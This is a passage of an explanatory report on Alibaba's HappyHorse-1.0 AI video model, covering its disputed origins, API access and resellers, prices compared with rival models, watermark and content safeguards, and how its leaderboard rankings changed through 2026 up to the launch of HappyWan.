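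If HappyHorse is related to daVinci-MagiHuman, Alibaba could have built it from the published weights, but would have had about two weeks at most. The daVinci-MagiHuman paper cites a web page that the team consulted on 22 March, so the paper came out no earlier than that. Judging by the vote counts, Artificial Analysis was probably testing HappyHorse by about 4 or 5 April. That is hardly enough time to turn a model that beat LTX 2.3 into one that beat Seedance 2.0.

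Alibaba and Sand.ai could instead have worked together in private, or Sand.ai could have supplied a stronger, unreleased version. Either would explain the match and is hard to rule out. But Alibaba's ATH has confirmed that Zheng Bo's team developed HappyHorse, and neither he nor Zhang Di is named as a contributor to the paper. Sand.ai also kept releasing models under its own name, and by August it had published the weights of MAGI-2 Preview, which has 114 billion parameters and uses 6 billion at a time.

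daVinci-MagiHuman does contain one piece of Alibaba technology, the encoder from Wan2.2. This says little about a partnership, since Alibaba had released Wan2.2 for anyone to use. JavisDiT++ contains Wan components too.

The simplest explanation is that the impostor sites copied from the daVinci-MagiHuman paper. They needed technical details for a model with no published ones, and the paper had recently described a fast new Chinese video model with sound. Copying would also explain why the happy-horse.art press release promised HappyHorse's full weights and code, which had been released for daVinci-MagiHuman but not for HappyHorse. The unconfirmed claim that HappyHorse was naturally good at portraits may have started the same way, since Chern and colleagues describe their model as particularly strong at generating people.

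The speed of the commercial service gives a little more evidence. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to expect a wait of one to five minutes, and its sample record shows a five-second 720p clip that took about 80 seconds, with almost no time in a queue. A sample on the *HappyHorse-1.0* page of Runware, another API provider, took 97 seconds. daVinci-MagiHuman makes a five-second clip in 38.4 seconds, even at 1080p. The difference could mean that HappyHorse is a larger model or takes more steps, but Alibaba might also use slower chips or spend some of the time on safety checks.

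fal's list of languages is harder to judge. fal gave it without the warnings it attached to the other figures, and as an official seller it could have got the list from Alibaba. But the list is identical to the one in the paper, including Cantonese as a separate entry, so it may have come from the same unofficial sites. A customer who needs German or French speech can check this easily by generating a few clips. Nobody outside Alibaba can check the number of parameters or layers in the same way.

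## How developers got access and what they paid

From 27 April 2026, developers could pay to use HappyHorse-1.0 through fal or Alibaba's own cloud service. A 10-second clip at 1080p cost $2.80 at fal and $2.40 at Alibaba. Some resellers later charged much less.

### From closed testing to launch

On 10 April, Alibaba's new HappyHorse account posted that the model was "still in the stable", according to ForkLog's *Alibaba's Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings*. Other people were already selling video clips under its name. fal's *How to use HappyHorse-1.0 in 2026?* (2026) describes the company's test of happyhorse.app, a site unconnected to the development team, where it spent about $4 on a five-second clip with sound. fal couldn't tell whether HappyHorse had made the clip. After the launch, fal charged $1.40 for five seconds of 1080p video from the real model.

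In an article last updated on 17 April, fal (2026) announced that the model would go live at 9 p.m. Pacific time on 26 April. That was around midday on 27 April in Beijing, so both dates appear in accounts of the launch.

On 20 April, Alibaba announced that invited business customers could test the HappyHorse API from 27 April on Bailian, its cloud platform for AI models, before a commercial launch in May, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026). ByteDance had opened the Seedance 2.0 API to customers worldwide the week before Alibaba's announcement. Alibaba's service was already working on 20 April, since the sample record in Alibaba Cloud's documentation is for a clip made that afternoon.

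The launch was wider than that plan. fal required no invitation or minimum spend. okmiku reported that Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, the English name for Bailian, listed the model with a price on 27 April. People who don't write software could use it through a HappyHorse website and Alibaba's Qwen app. On 28 April, *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0* (van Weelie, 2026) mentioned a 10% discount for early users of Model Studio. It is unclear whether some customers in China still needed an invitation until May.

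### Who runs the model

An API partner is a reseller that also handles the technical connection. It gives each customer a key (a password for software), receives requests, returns the clips and bills the customer. It may run the model on its own computers or forward requests to the model's maker. Alibaba keeps HappyHorse's weights private, so a partner can run the model itself only if Alibaba gives it a copy.

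Customers use resellers mainly for convenience. fal offered more than 600 models through one account, so a developer could switch to a newer model without signing up with another company.

OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models, says on its page *Alibaba: HappyHorse 1.0* (2026) that it sends every request to Alibaba, the only provider listed. The page gives the release date as 24 June, but that must be when OpenRouter added the model, two days after Alibaba launched version 1.1. Another reseller, EmpirioLabs, names Alibaba Cloud as the provider and Singapore as the location.

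Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, also seems to forward requests. It calls HappyHorse a third-party model, and an earlier version of its page labeled the model "Proxied". Sample responses on the current page include the label "BYOK" ("bring your own key"), which suggests that customers can use a key from their own Alibaba account. Pixazo's *HappyHorse 1.0 API* tells developers to send requests to Pixazo's gateway but doesn't specify whose computers make the clips. Neither company says when access began.

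fal's role is harder to determine. fal (2026) promoted its fast infrastructure in its launch press release, which suggests that it runs the model itself. Ten days earlier, though, it was still evaluating whether its speed improvements would work for HappyHorse. fal's API documentation also uses Alibaba's internal name for the model, "happyhorse-1.0-t2v", and has the same limits on prompts and clip length as Alibaba Cloud. fal probably forwards requests too, but it hasn't confirmed this.

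A fault at Alibaba affects every company that forwards requests there. A version of OpenRouter's page from August or later showed that the model had been reachable 100% of the time over three days but had an availability of 61.68%, a figure that counts errors and empty responses as failures. The page shows little sign of traffic, so a few failed requests could explain much of the gap.

It also matters for privacy. Cloudflare advertises "zero data retention", which normally means a company doesn't store prompts or results after handling a request. It is unclear whether the promise covers Alibaba, which keeps finished clips for 24 hours so customers can download them. Alibaba Cloud lists only Singapore and Beijing as regions for the model, and the model isn't available through OpenRouter's option for keeping requests inside the EU.

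Customers can also lose access. Runware has marked HappyHorse-1.0 as deprecated, meaning it plans to switch the model off, and tells customers to move to Alibaba's Wan 3.0. If HappyHorse-1.0 had open weights, customers could keep running it themselves.

### Making a request

fal launched HappyHorse with four endpoints, which are web addresses for different kinds of job. Two were for text-to-video and image-to-video. Reference-to-video takes pictures of a character and keeps the character's appearance the same in a new scene, without having to use any of the pictures as the first frame. Video editing changes all or part of an existing clip according to written instructions, with up to five reference images as a guide.

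For text-to-video, a developer only has to supply a prompt. Alibaba Cloud cuts off anything past 2,500 characters, so instructions at the end of a longer prompt may have no effect. The developer can also set the resolution, the length (five seconds by default), the aspect ratio (such as widescreen, vertical or square) and the seed, a number that controls the random starting point.

Reusing a seed helps a developer see the effect of changing one word in a prompt. Alibaba Cloud warns that the same seed won't always produce an identical clip.

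The developer's software sends a prompt to Alibaba Cloud and immediately receives a task number. It then checks the task about every 15 seconds until the status changes from "pending" or "running" to "succeeded" or "failed". If the task succeeds, the software receives a link to an MP4 file. The link expires after 24 hours and Alibaba Cloud deletes the file, so the developer has to save a copy.

fal's software does the checking automatically. Magnific's *Alibaba ATH Happy Horse 1.0 integration* recommends webhooks for large applications, which means that Magnific notifies the customer's software when a clip is ready.

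The providers also offer different features. WaveSpeedAI's *Happy Horse 1.0 API* has a fifth endpoint, for extending existing videos. Magnific accepts up to nine reference images of characters. OpenRouter accepts text and images but not video, so customers can't use it to edit videos. The default resolution is 720p on WaveSpeedAI and 1080p on Alibaba Cloud and fal.

In OpenRouter's test clips, HappyHorse tied for first among 28 models at a ball bouncing down an upward-moving escalator and at matching a man's walk to his reflection in a mirror. It tied for 22nd when a traffic light had to change from red to green to amber, and for 17th when five candles had to go out from left to right. Each result is for only one prompt, but they suggest that a scene with a strict order of events may take several attempts, and the customer pays for every finished clip.

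### What it cost

fal charged $0.14 for each second of video at 720p and $0.28 at 1080p. According to okmiku, Alibaba's own prices at launch ranged from $0.14 to $0.24, depending on resolution. Atlas Cloud compared four resellers in May and found that three of them, including itself, charged exactly the same. The fourth, Kie, was slightly dearer at 720p and slightly cheaper at 1080p.

| Seller | Date in 2026 | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | 10 seconds at 1080p | Source |
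|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fal | From 27 April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $2.80 | fal |
| Alibaba Cloud | 27 April | $0.14 | $0.24 | $2.40 | okmiku |
| WaveSpeed, Atlas Cloud | May | $0.14 | $0.28 | $2.80 | Atlas Cloud |
| Kie | May | About $0.155 | About $0.265 | About $2.65 | Atlas Cloud |
| Alibaba Cloud | October | – | $0.24 | $2.40 | Artificial Analysis |
| OpenRouter | August or later | $0.0988 | $0.1694 | $1.69 | OpenRouter |
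| EmpirioLabs | Undated | $0.10 | $0.15 | $1.50 | EmpirioLabs |

OpenRouter's prices are about 29% below Alibaba's list prices at both resolutions, which suggests that OpenRouter applies a single discount to Alibaba's price list, though it doesn't say so.

Artificial Analysis listed HappyHorse-1.0 at $14.40 a minute in October, or $0.24 a second, the same as Alibaba's launch price at 1080p. A minute would cost $16.80 at fal's 1080p price and $5.93 at OpenRouter's 720p price. The prices differ because Artificial Analysis uses the maker's own API at 1080p with default settings, while resellers set their own prices and may advertise the cheaper resolution.

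Default settings can also lead customers to pay more than they expect. Someone who requests a five-second clip without choosing a resolution would pay $1.40 at fal and $0.70 at WaveSpeed, although the two companies charge the same rates.

A price per minute also leaves out the cost of rejected clips. HappyHorse clips can't be longer than 15 seconds, so a 30-second advertisement needs at least two. At fal's 1080p price, two 15-second clips would cost $8.40, or $25.20 if the customer made three versions of each and kept the best. Alibaba Cloud counts only successful tasks in its usage figures, so technical failures should be free, but customers still pay for clips they don't like.

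Atlas Cloud described prepaid credit packs priced in yuan, the largest of which was 57% below the list price. The credits in that pack expired after 90 days, so a customer who didn't use them all would save less than 57%.

### Prices of rival models

fal's own price list from 17 April gives the fairest comparison with other models at launch, because it covers the same seller ten days earlier. Sora 2 Pro cost $0.50 a second at 1080p and the full version of Google's Veo 3 cost $0.40, so HappyHorse at $0.28 was a good deal cheaper than both. But Alibaba's older Wan 2.5 cost only $0.05 a second, and Hailuo-02 Pro, from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost $0.08 at 1080p. Before it knew the price, fal had predicted that HappyHorse would be in the middle to upper part of the range, and it was right.

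Seedance 2.0 cost about the same as HappyHorse in April. CnTechPost reported that ByteDance charged 1 yuan (about $0.15) a second for Seedance, whose highest resolution was then 720p. HappyHorse cost $0.14 a second at that resolution.

By October, Artificial Analysis listed HappyHorse at $14.40 a minute for 1080p video, well below Seedance 2.0 at $22.45 and Veo 3.1 at $24.00. ByteDance had presumably added a 1080p option by then, so Seedance's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that ByteDance had raised its prices. Other well-known models still cost less than HappyHorse. Kling 3.0 cost $10.08 a minute, its Omni version cost $8.40, and Google's faster version of Veo 3.1 cost $7.20.

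### The open release that never came

The site happy-horse.art and the Barchart press release for happyhorses.io both promised an open release, although the code and weights were still "coming soon".

fal added to the confusion at first. Its article of 17 April reported that HappyHorse's team had announced an open-source release, while warning that nobody had published any weights. By the launch, fal had reversed this. Its product page acknowledged that others in the industry expected an open model, but stated that HappyHorse-1.0 would be closed and "not be licensable". A company therefore couldn't even pay for a private copy to run on its own computers.

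The later statement is more reliable because fal made it as an official partner selling the model, while the earlier one relied on websites fal couldn't verify. There is also no sign that Alibaba released the weights afterwards. If it had, other companies could have run the model and competed on price, but OpenRouter still listed Alibaba as the only provider in August or later. In October, Artificial Analysis named MiniMax H3 and two versions of Cosmos 3 as the leading open-weight models for silent image-to-video, but not HappyHorse, which had led the whole category in April.

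### fal's press release and its correction

fal's press release of 27 April contained some obvious mistakes. It called HappyHorse the first video model to reach the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which can't be true, since other models were there before it. It also quoted the scores from early April, which were already out of date. And it presented the unverified 40-layer design as fact, whereas fal's product page at least said "reportedly".

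fal apparently issued a correction on 29 April, but its exact contents are uncertain. The only available description is on a stock-promotion page, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (BABA) Launches Industry-Leading HappyHorse-1.0 AI Video Model* (2026). According to that page, fal changed details about the model's ownership, its capabilities and the terms of sale. The page looks machine-written, with a stray word count left in the text, and it wrongly claims that OpenAI's Sora had no sound of its own.

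The most plausible correction is the change to the model's credited owner. The original release credited "Alibaba's Taotian Future Life Lab under the Alibaba Token Hub division", while the stock page credits only the Token Hub business group. Alibaba had itself credited Token Hub on 10 April, so it may have asked fal to remove the name of Taotian, its shopping group. There is no reliable evidence of what else fal corrected.

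### Safeguards

Alibaba Cloud adds the word "HappyHorse" to the lower right corner of each clip by default, but customers can turn this watermark off with one setting, so it does little to stop anyone who wants to pass a clip off as real. Cloudflare and Runware offer the same setting, while fal doesn't list one. Neither Alibaba Cloud's API reference nor fal's mentions an invisible watermark or a digital record of the clip's origin, either of which would be harder to notice and remove.

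fal checks both the request and the finished clip for prohibited content. Customers can turn off this safety checker only if fal has authorised their account, and fal checks all other requests even if the customer asks it not to. This is the strongest safeguard that any of the providers documents. However, fal's API reference doesn't explain what the checker blocks.

The API pages from Alibaba Cloud, fal and Cloudflare set no specific rules about real people's faces or copyrighted characters, though Cloudflare links to Alibaba's general legal terms, which may include some. The lack of detail matters most for reference-to-video, where a user could upload several photographs of a real person and request a new scene of that person. ByteDance had already blocked uploaded pictures of real faces in CapCut after Hollywood's complaints, but there is no record of Alibaba announcing a similar restriction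 for HappyHorse.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a safety report on HappyHorse-1.0 either. It may still filter requests on its own servers, but without documentation, developers could learn what it blocks only by having requests rejected.

fal also promised customers "full commercial rights" to their clips. That allows a business to use a clip in an advertisement as far as fal is concerned, but it wouldn't prevent a film studio from suing if the clip showed one of its characters.

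## How long HappyHorse-1.0 kept its lead

HappyHorse-1.0 held first place for silent text-to-video for at least ten weeks, from 7 April to 16 June 2026. By 24 August, Google's Gemini Omni Flash had replaced it in first place for silent image-to-video. In late October, HappyHorse-1.0 was twelfth for image-to-video with sound. Most of the models above it by then were newer, but it had also lost ground to Seedance 2.0, which it had nearly tied in April.

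### When it lost first place

The leaderboards change constantly. The dates below are when copies were saved, so each change of leader happened sometime between two of those dates.

| Board | First seen in first place | Last seen there | First seen behind another model | Leader at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, silent | 7 April | 16 June | Probably by 12 October | Unclear |
| Image-to-video, silent | 7 April | Probably May or later | 24 August | Gemini Omni Flash |
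| Text-to-video, audio | 10 April | About late April | 16 June | Seedance 2.0, with an equal score |
| Image-to-video, audio | No reliable record | – | 7 April | Seedance 2.0 |

HappyHorse's longest lead was in silent text-to-video, and it is also the one whose end date is hardest to determine. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis still had HappyHorse 84 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 in that category. It later replaced the prompts and stopped counting votes on the old ones, so every model's score had to be rebuilt from new votes. HappyHorse may therefore never have been overtaken on the original prompts.

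Two sources suggest that another model led by the autumn. Pinggy (2026), a software company's blog, wrote in a guide dated 12 October that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had moved to the top over the summer, but it didn't specify which leaderboard. Machine Heart's (机器之心) *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026) reported that Utopai X, a film company's model, ranked second for text-to-video at the end of September and was the highest-ranked American model. The leader was therefore not American, which is consistent with Wan 3.0 or Seedance 2.5 leading, but also with HappyHorse still being first.

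For silent image-to-video, an undated guide on RCTV, a small website, still listed HappyHorse first. According to the guide, a feature that Elon Musk had promised for April was overdue, so the guide probably dates from May or later. On 24 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini Omni Flash first with 1365 points, followed by MiniMax H3 (1346), Seedance 2.0 (1337) and two versions of Grok Imagine, from Musk's xAI (1328 and 1325). HappyHorse wasn't in the top five, so if it was still on the board, it had at most 1325 points.

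Two of those five models, Seedance 2.0 and the older Grok Imagine, were already out when HappyHorse appeared. HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 57 points in mid-April but trailed it by at least 12 in August. New competitors don't explain this reversal very well, because a new model's arrival doesn't change which of two older clips a viewer prefers. Artificial Analysis may have changed the prompts, the voters or the clips.

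The version on sale may also have been weaker than the one voters saw in April. In June, Artificial Analysis still listed HappyHorse's API as "Coming soon", though fal had been selling access for seven weeks. By August, Artificial Analysis listed a price. If it made new clips through the public API in between, its voters would have judged the commercial version for the first time, but there is no evidence that it did.

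HappyHorse-1.0 led text-to-video with sound so narrowly that the date it lost the lead means little. In image-to-video with sound, it started one point behind Seedance 2.0 and was 107 points behind by 24 August. With that gap, Seedance 2.0 should win about 65% of votes between the two.

### How other leads compare

HappyHorse-1.0 stayed at the top for ten weeks, much longer than the model it overtook. Seedance 2.0 had led silent text-to-video for only five days at that point, according to Machine Heart.

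Seedance 2.0 did much better in image-to-video with sound. It ranked first in the April records that give both models' scores and again on 24 August, so it may have led for about four and a half months, though HappyHorse may have passed it for a few hours or days in April. Gemini Omni Flash led silent image-to-video on 24 August and 26 October, a lead of at least nine weeks if no model overtook it in between. HappyHorse's longest lead was about as long, and both figures are minimums.

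The length of a lead also depends on how many strong models come out, and HappyHorse had little new competition in the spring. In the month before 16 June, Artificial Analysis added only one model to its text-to-video board with sound, Agnes-Video-V2.0, which came last. In the month before 24 August, it added five models to the image-to-video board with sound, and one of them, MiniMax H3, went almost straight to the top.

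### The rankings in late October

The 26 October leaderboard for image-to-video with sound is the latest that shows HappyHorse's place among both open and closed models. The last column gives the share of votes that HappyHorse-1.0 should win against each model, based on the difference in their scores.

| Place | Model | Score | Released in 2026 | HappyHorse-1.0's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
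| 1 | MiniMax H3 | 1140 ±16 | July | 36% |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max | 1138 ±15 | October | 37% |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1138 ±17 | July | 37% |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 ±17 | August | 37% |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1127 ±16 | August | 38% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1121 ±18 | March | 39% |
| 10 | HappyHorse-1.1 | 1061 ±17 | June | 47% |
| 12 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1042 ±17 | April | – |
| 13 | Veo 3.1 | 1028 ±17 | January | 52% |
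| 18 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1000 (fixed) | February | 56% |

MiniMax H3 was 98 points ahead of HappyHorse-1.0, so it should win about 64% of votes between them. The gap has a margin of error of about 23 points, which puts the expected share between 61% and 67%. HappyHorse's own largest lead, for silent text-to-video in April, was slightly more than 98 points.

Of the eleven models ranked above HappyHorse-1.0, all but Seedance 2.0 came out after it. HappyHorse was still ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, which were already on sale in April.

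The top seven models were within 19 points of one another, too close to pick a winner. Artificial Analysis gave HappyHorse-1.0 a plausible range of eleventh to thirteenth, which put it outside that group.

MiniMax H3, which ranked eleven places above HappyHorse, also has open weights. A company could download it or pay MiniMax $4.80 a minute to use it, a third of HappyHorse's price. H3 ranked higher even though Artificial Analysis tested it at 768p, a lower resolution than HappyHorse's 1080p.

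On the same day, Gemini Omni Flash still led silent image-to-video with 1368, and MiniMax H3 had 1356.

Artificial Analysis has since moved both text-to-video and image-to-video to version 2.1. In *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which covers text-to-video with sound, MiniMax H3 is first with 1159 ±13 and Pika H3 Flex is second with 1124 ±14. The next model, LTX-2.5 Fast, has only 939. In *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 (1133 ±15) and Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3 (1120 ±14) are close enough to be tied. Both lists leave out closed models, so HappyHorse does not appear in either.

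### Why 1392 and 1042 are not comparable

HappyHorse-1.0 scored 1392 for silent image-to-video in early April and 1042 for image-to-video with sound in October. If the two scores were on the same scale, the 350-point gap would mean that the April model would beat the October one in about 88% of votes, although they are supposed to be the same model.

Most of the 350-point difference has nothing to do with HappyHorse getting worse:

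- 231 points separate the two boards. In early April, when HappyHorse had 1392 without sound, it had 1161 with sound.
- 77 points are the fall on the board with sound between early April and 24 August, from 1161 to 1084. This part may reflect worse results.
- 42 points are the fall on that board between 24 August and 26 October, when Artificial Analysis changed the reference model.

HappyHorse's score fell 42 points between August and October, but it gained 30 points relative to Kling 3.0 Pro. In August the reference model was Seedance 1.5 pro, fixed at 1000, and Kling 3.0 Pro scored 1072. By October Artificial Analysis had made Kling 3.0 Pro the reference, fixed at 1000, which by itself would lower every model's score by 72 points.

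The prompts, voters and clips can also differ between versions. In October, Artificial Analysis announced that version 2.1 of the image test would bring 1080p videos to the silent board, which suggests that voters had been watching lower-resolution clips. If that was already true in April, HappyHorse's sharper picture can't have done much to win it first place for silent image-to-video.

It is safer to take two models from the same board on the same day and look only at the gap between them. Here are HappyHorse-1.0's gaps on the image-to-video board with sound, where a plus means that HappyHorse was ahead:

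| Opponent | 24 August | 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −107 | −79 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | −22 | −19 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0 | +14 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | +12 | +42 |
| PixVerse V6 | +19 | +18 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | +24 | +26 |

HappyHorse's score fell between these dates, but it did about as well as before, or better, against all six models. Only the changes against Kling and Seedance are larger than the likely error, and the Seedance change is only slightly larger. The Seedance comparison is also less reliable because Artificial Analysis labelled its Seedance 2.0 entry "720p" in August but not in October, and may have replaced the clips.

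The gap with Seedance 2.0 is still the best measure of how HappyHorse's standing changed, since both models were on the boards from the start. On this image-to-video board, the gap was one point in early April, 107 in August and 79 in October. Arena's separate image-to-video ranking moved the same way, though by less, so HappyHorse seems to have lost ground in image-to-video. The evidence for text-to-video ends in June.

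Comparing two models by their leads over a third is unreliable when those leads come from different versions of a test. In June, HappyHorse led Kling 3.0 Pro by 118 points for text-to-video with sound. MiniMax H3 leads Kling by 159 points on version 2.1 of that test, which is 41 points more. But HappyHorse's own lead over Kling changed by 30 points between two versions of the image board, so a 41-point difference is weak evidence that MiniMax H3 is better.

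### HappyHorse-1.1 and Wan 3.0

Alibaba released HappyHorse-1.1 on 22 June, eight weeks after developers could first buy version 1.0. According to 华尔街见闻, the company claimed livelier motion, more consistent characters and objects, closer adherence to instructions, better visual texture and better sound.

On 24 August, version 1.1 had 1106 points for image-to-video with sound and version 1.0 had 1084. The gap was 22 points, give or take about 10, so the new version was probably better, but it should win only about 53% of votes between the two. In October the gap was 19 points, give or take about 24, which is too uncertain to confirm an improvement. A single overall score also can't show which of the five claims were true.

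The Thai news site PostToday, in *HappyHorse 1.1 โมเดลสร้างวีดีโอจาก Alibaba ที่ใกล้เคียง Seedance* (2026), presented the new version as a low-cost model for businesses that came close to Seedance 2.0. In October, version 1.1 cost $10.80 a minute, a quarter less than version 1.0 and less than half as much as Seedance 2.0. Its quality was not as close as PostToday suggested. Seedance 2.0 was 85 points ahead in August, enough to win about 62% of votes between the two.

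In August, the older Wan 2.7, from Alibaba's other team, had 1085 points on the same board, practically the same as HappyHorse-1.0. Both models came out in April, so the two teams had produced about equally good models for this task in the same month, but only one became famous. Sand.ai, the company behind daVinci-MagiHuman, had also passed HappyHorse-1.0 with its open model MAGI-2 Preview, which had 1100 points.

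Wan 3.0 followed in August. On 26 October it was 66 points ahead of HappyHorse-1.1, which means it should win about 59% of votes between the two. Its rank could plausibly have been anywhere from first to seventh. It isn't in Artificial Analysis's lists of open-weight models, so Alibaba apparently hasn't released its weights, unlike those of the early Wan models.

Wan 3.0 also entered the top three of Arena's video ranking in the week ending 6 September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the week ending 15 November, ten weeks later, it had fallen to eighth, behind both Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5, according to a later edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

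According to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests AI models, ranked Wan 3.0 second among Chinese models for image-to-video in October, with 66.63 points to MiniMax H3's 71.46. Wan 3.0 was slightly ahead of MiniMax H3 in basic abilities, 68.51 to 67.10, but well behind in practical applications, 64.75 to 75.82. Seedance 2.5 tied for third with a version of Kling, at 64.63. SuperCLUE gave zero for any prompt a model couldn't complete, and Seedance 2.5's restrictions on real people and other content blocked some prompts. Part of Wan 3.0's advantage over Seedance may therefore come from looser restrictions rather than better video.

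### HappyWan

Alibaba announced HappyWan in the early hours of 8 December 2026. In the official text accompanying IT之家's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026), the company describes it as a new model built on the foundations of Wan and HappyHorse, with an upgraded architecture. Alibaba hasn't specified whether HappyWan reuses parts of the earlier networks or only their data and the teams' experience.

The developer is ATH's multimodal generation laboratory, where Alibaba says it concentrated staff and computing power for the project. The new name and the pooled resources suggest the company has at least partly merged the work of its two video teams.

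HappyWan makes clips of up to 45 seconds in one go, three times HappyHorse-1.0's limit. Alibaba calls this the longest in the world. An advertiser can therefore generate a whole 30-second commercial, including changes of camera angle, without joining shorter clips in which the actor's face or clothes may not match. Alibaba promises that people and objects will stay consistent throughout.

Users can also give HappyWan up to 70 references: 50 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. Seedance 2.0 accepted 15 at launch. Users can provide a rough sketch to indicate where characters should stand and how the camera should follow them. After generating a clip, they can change a shot or an action at a particular moment without changing the rest. Alibaba also says HappyWan supports dozens of languages and dialects.

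第一财经's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026) reported that the model was already available through its own website, Alibaba's Qwen services and the outside platforms LibTV and Flova. API prices start at 0.3 yuan a second, or 13.5 yuan (roughly $2) for a full 45-second clip, which is less than a 10-second 1080p clip from HappyHorse-1.0 cost at launch. However, the model has two price tiers, standard and Prime, and the lowest price may be for a lower resolution.

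The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tried HappyWan on a dance video, a science-fiction trailer and a short drama. It published an enthusiastic review, *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026), on the morning of the launch. One reviewer's selection of clips is much weaker evidence than thousands of blind votes.

Even a Video Arena score would leave out much of what is new in HappyWan. Artificial Analysis uses ten-second clips and single starting pictures, so the score would not show whether a face stays the same for 45 seconds or whether the model can keep track of 50 pictures.
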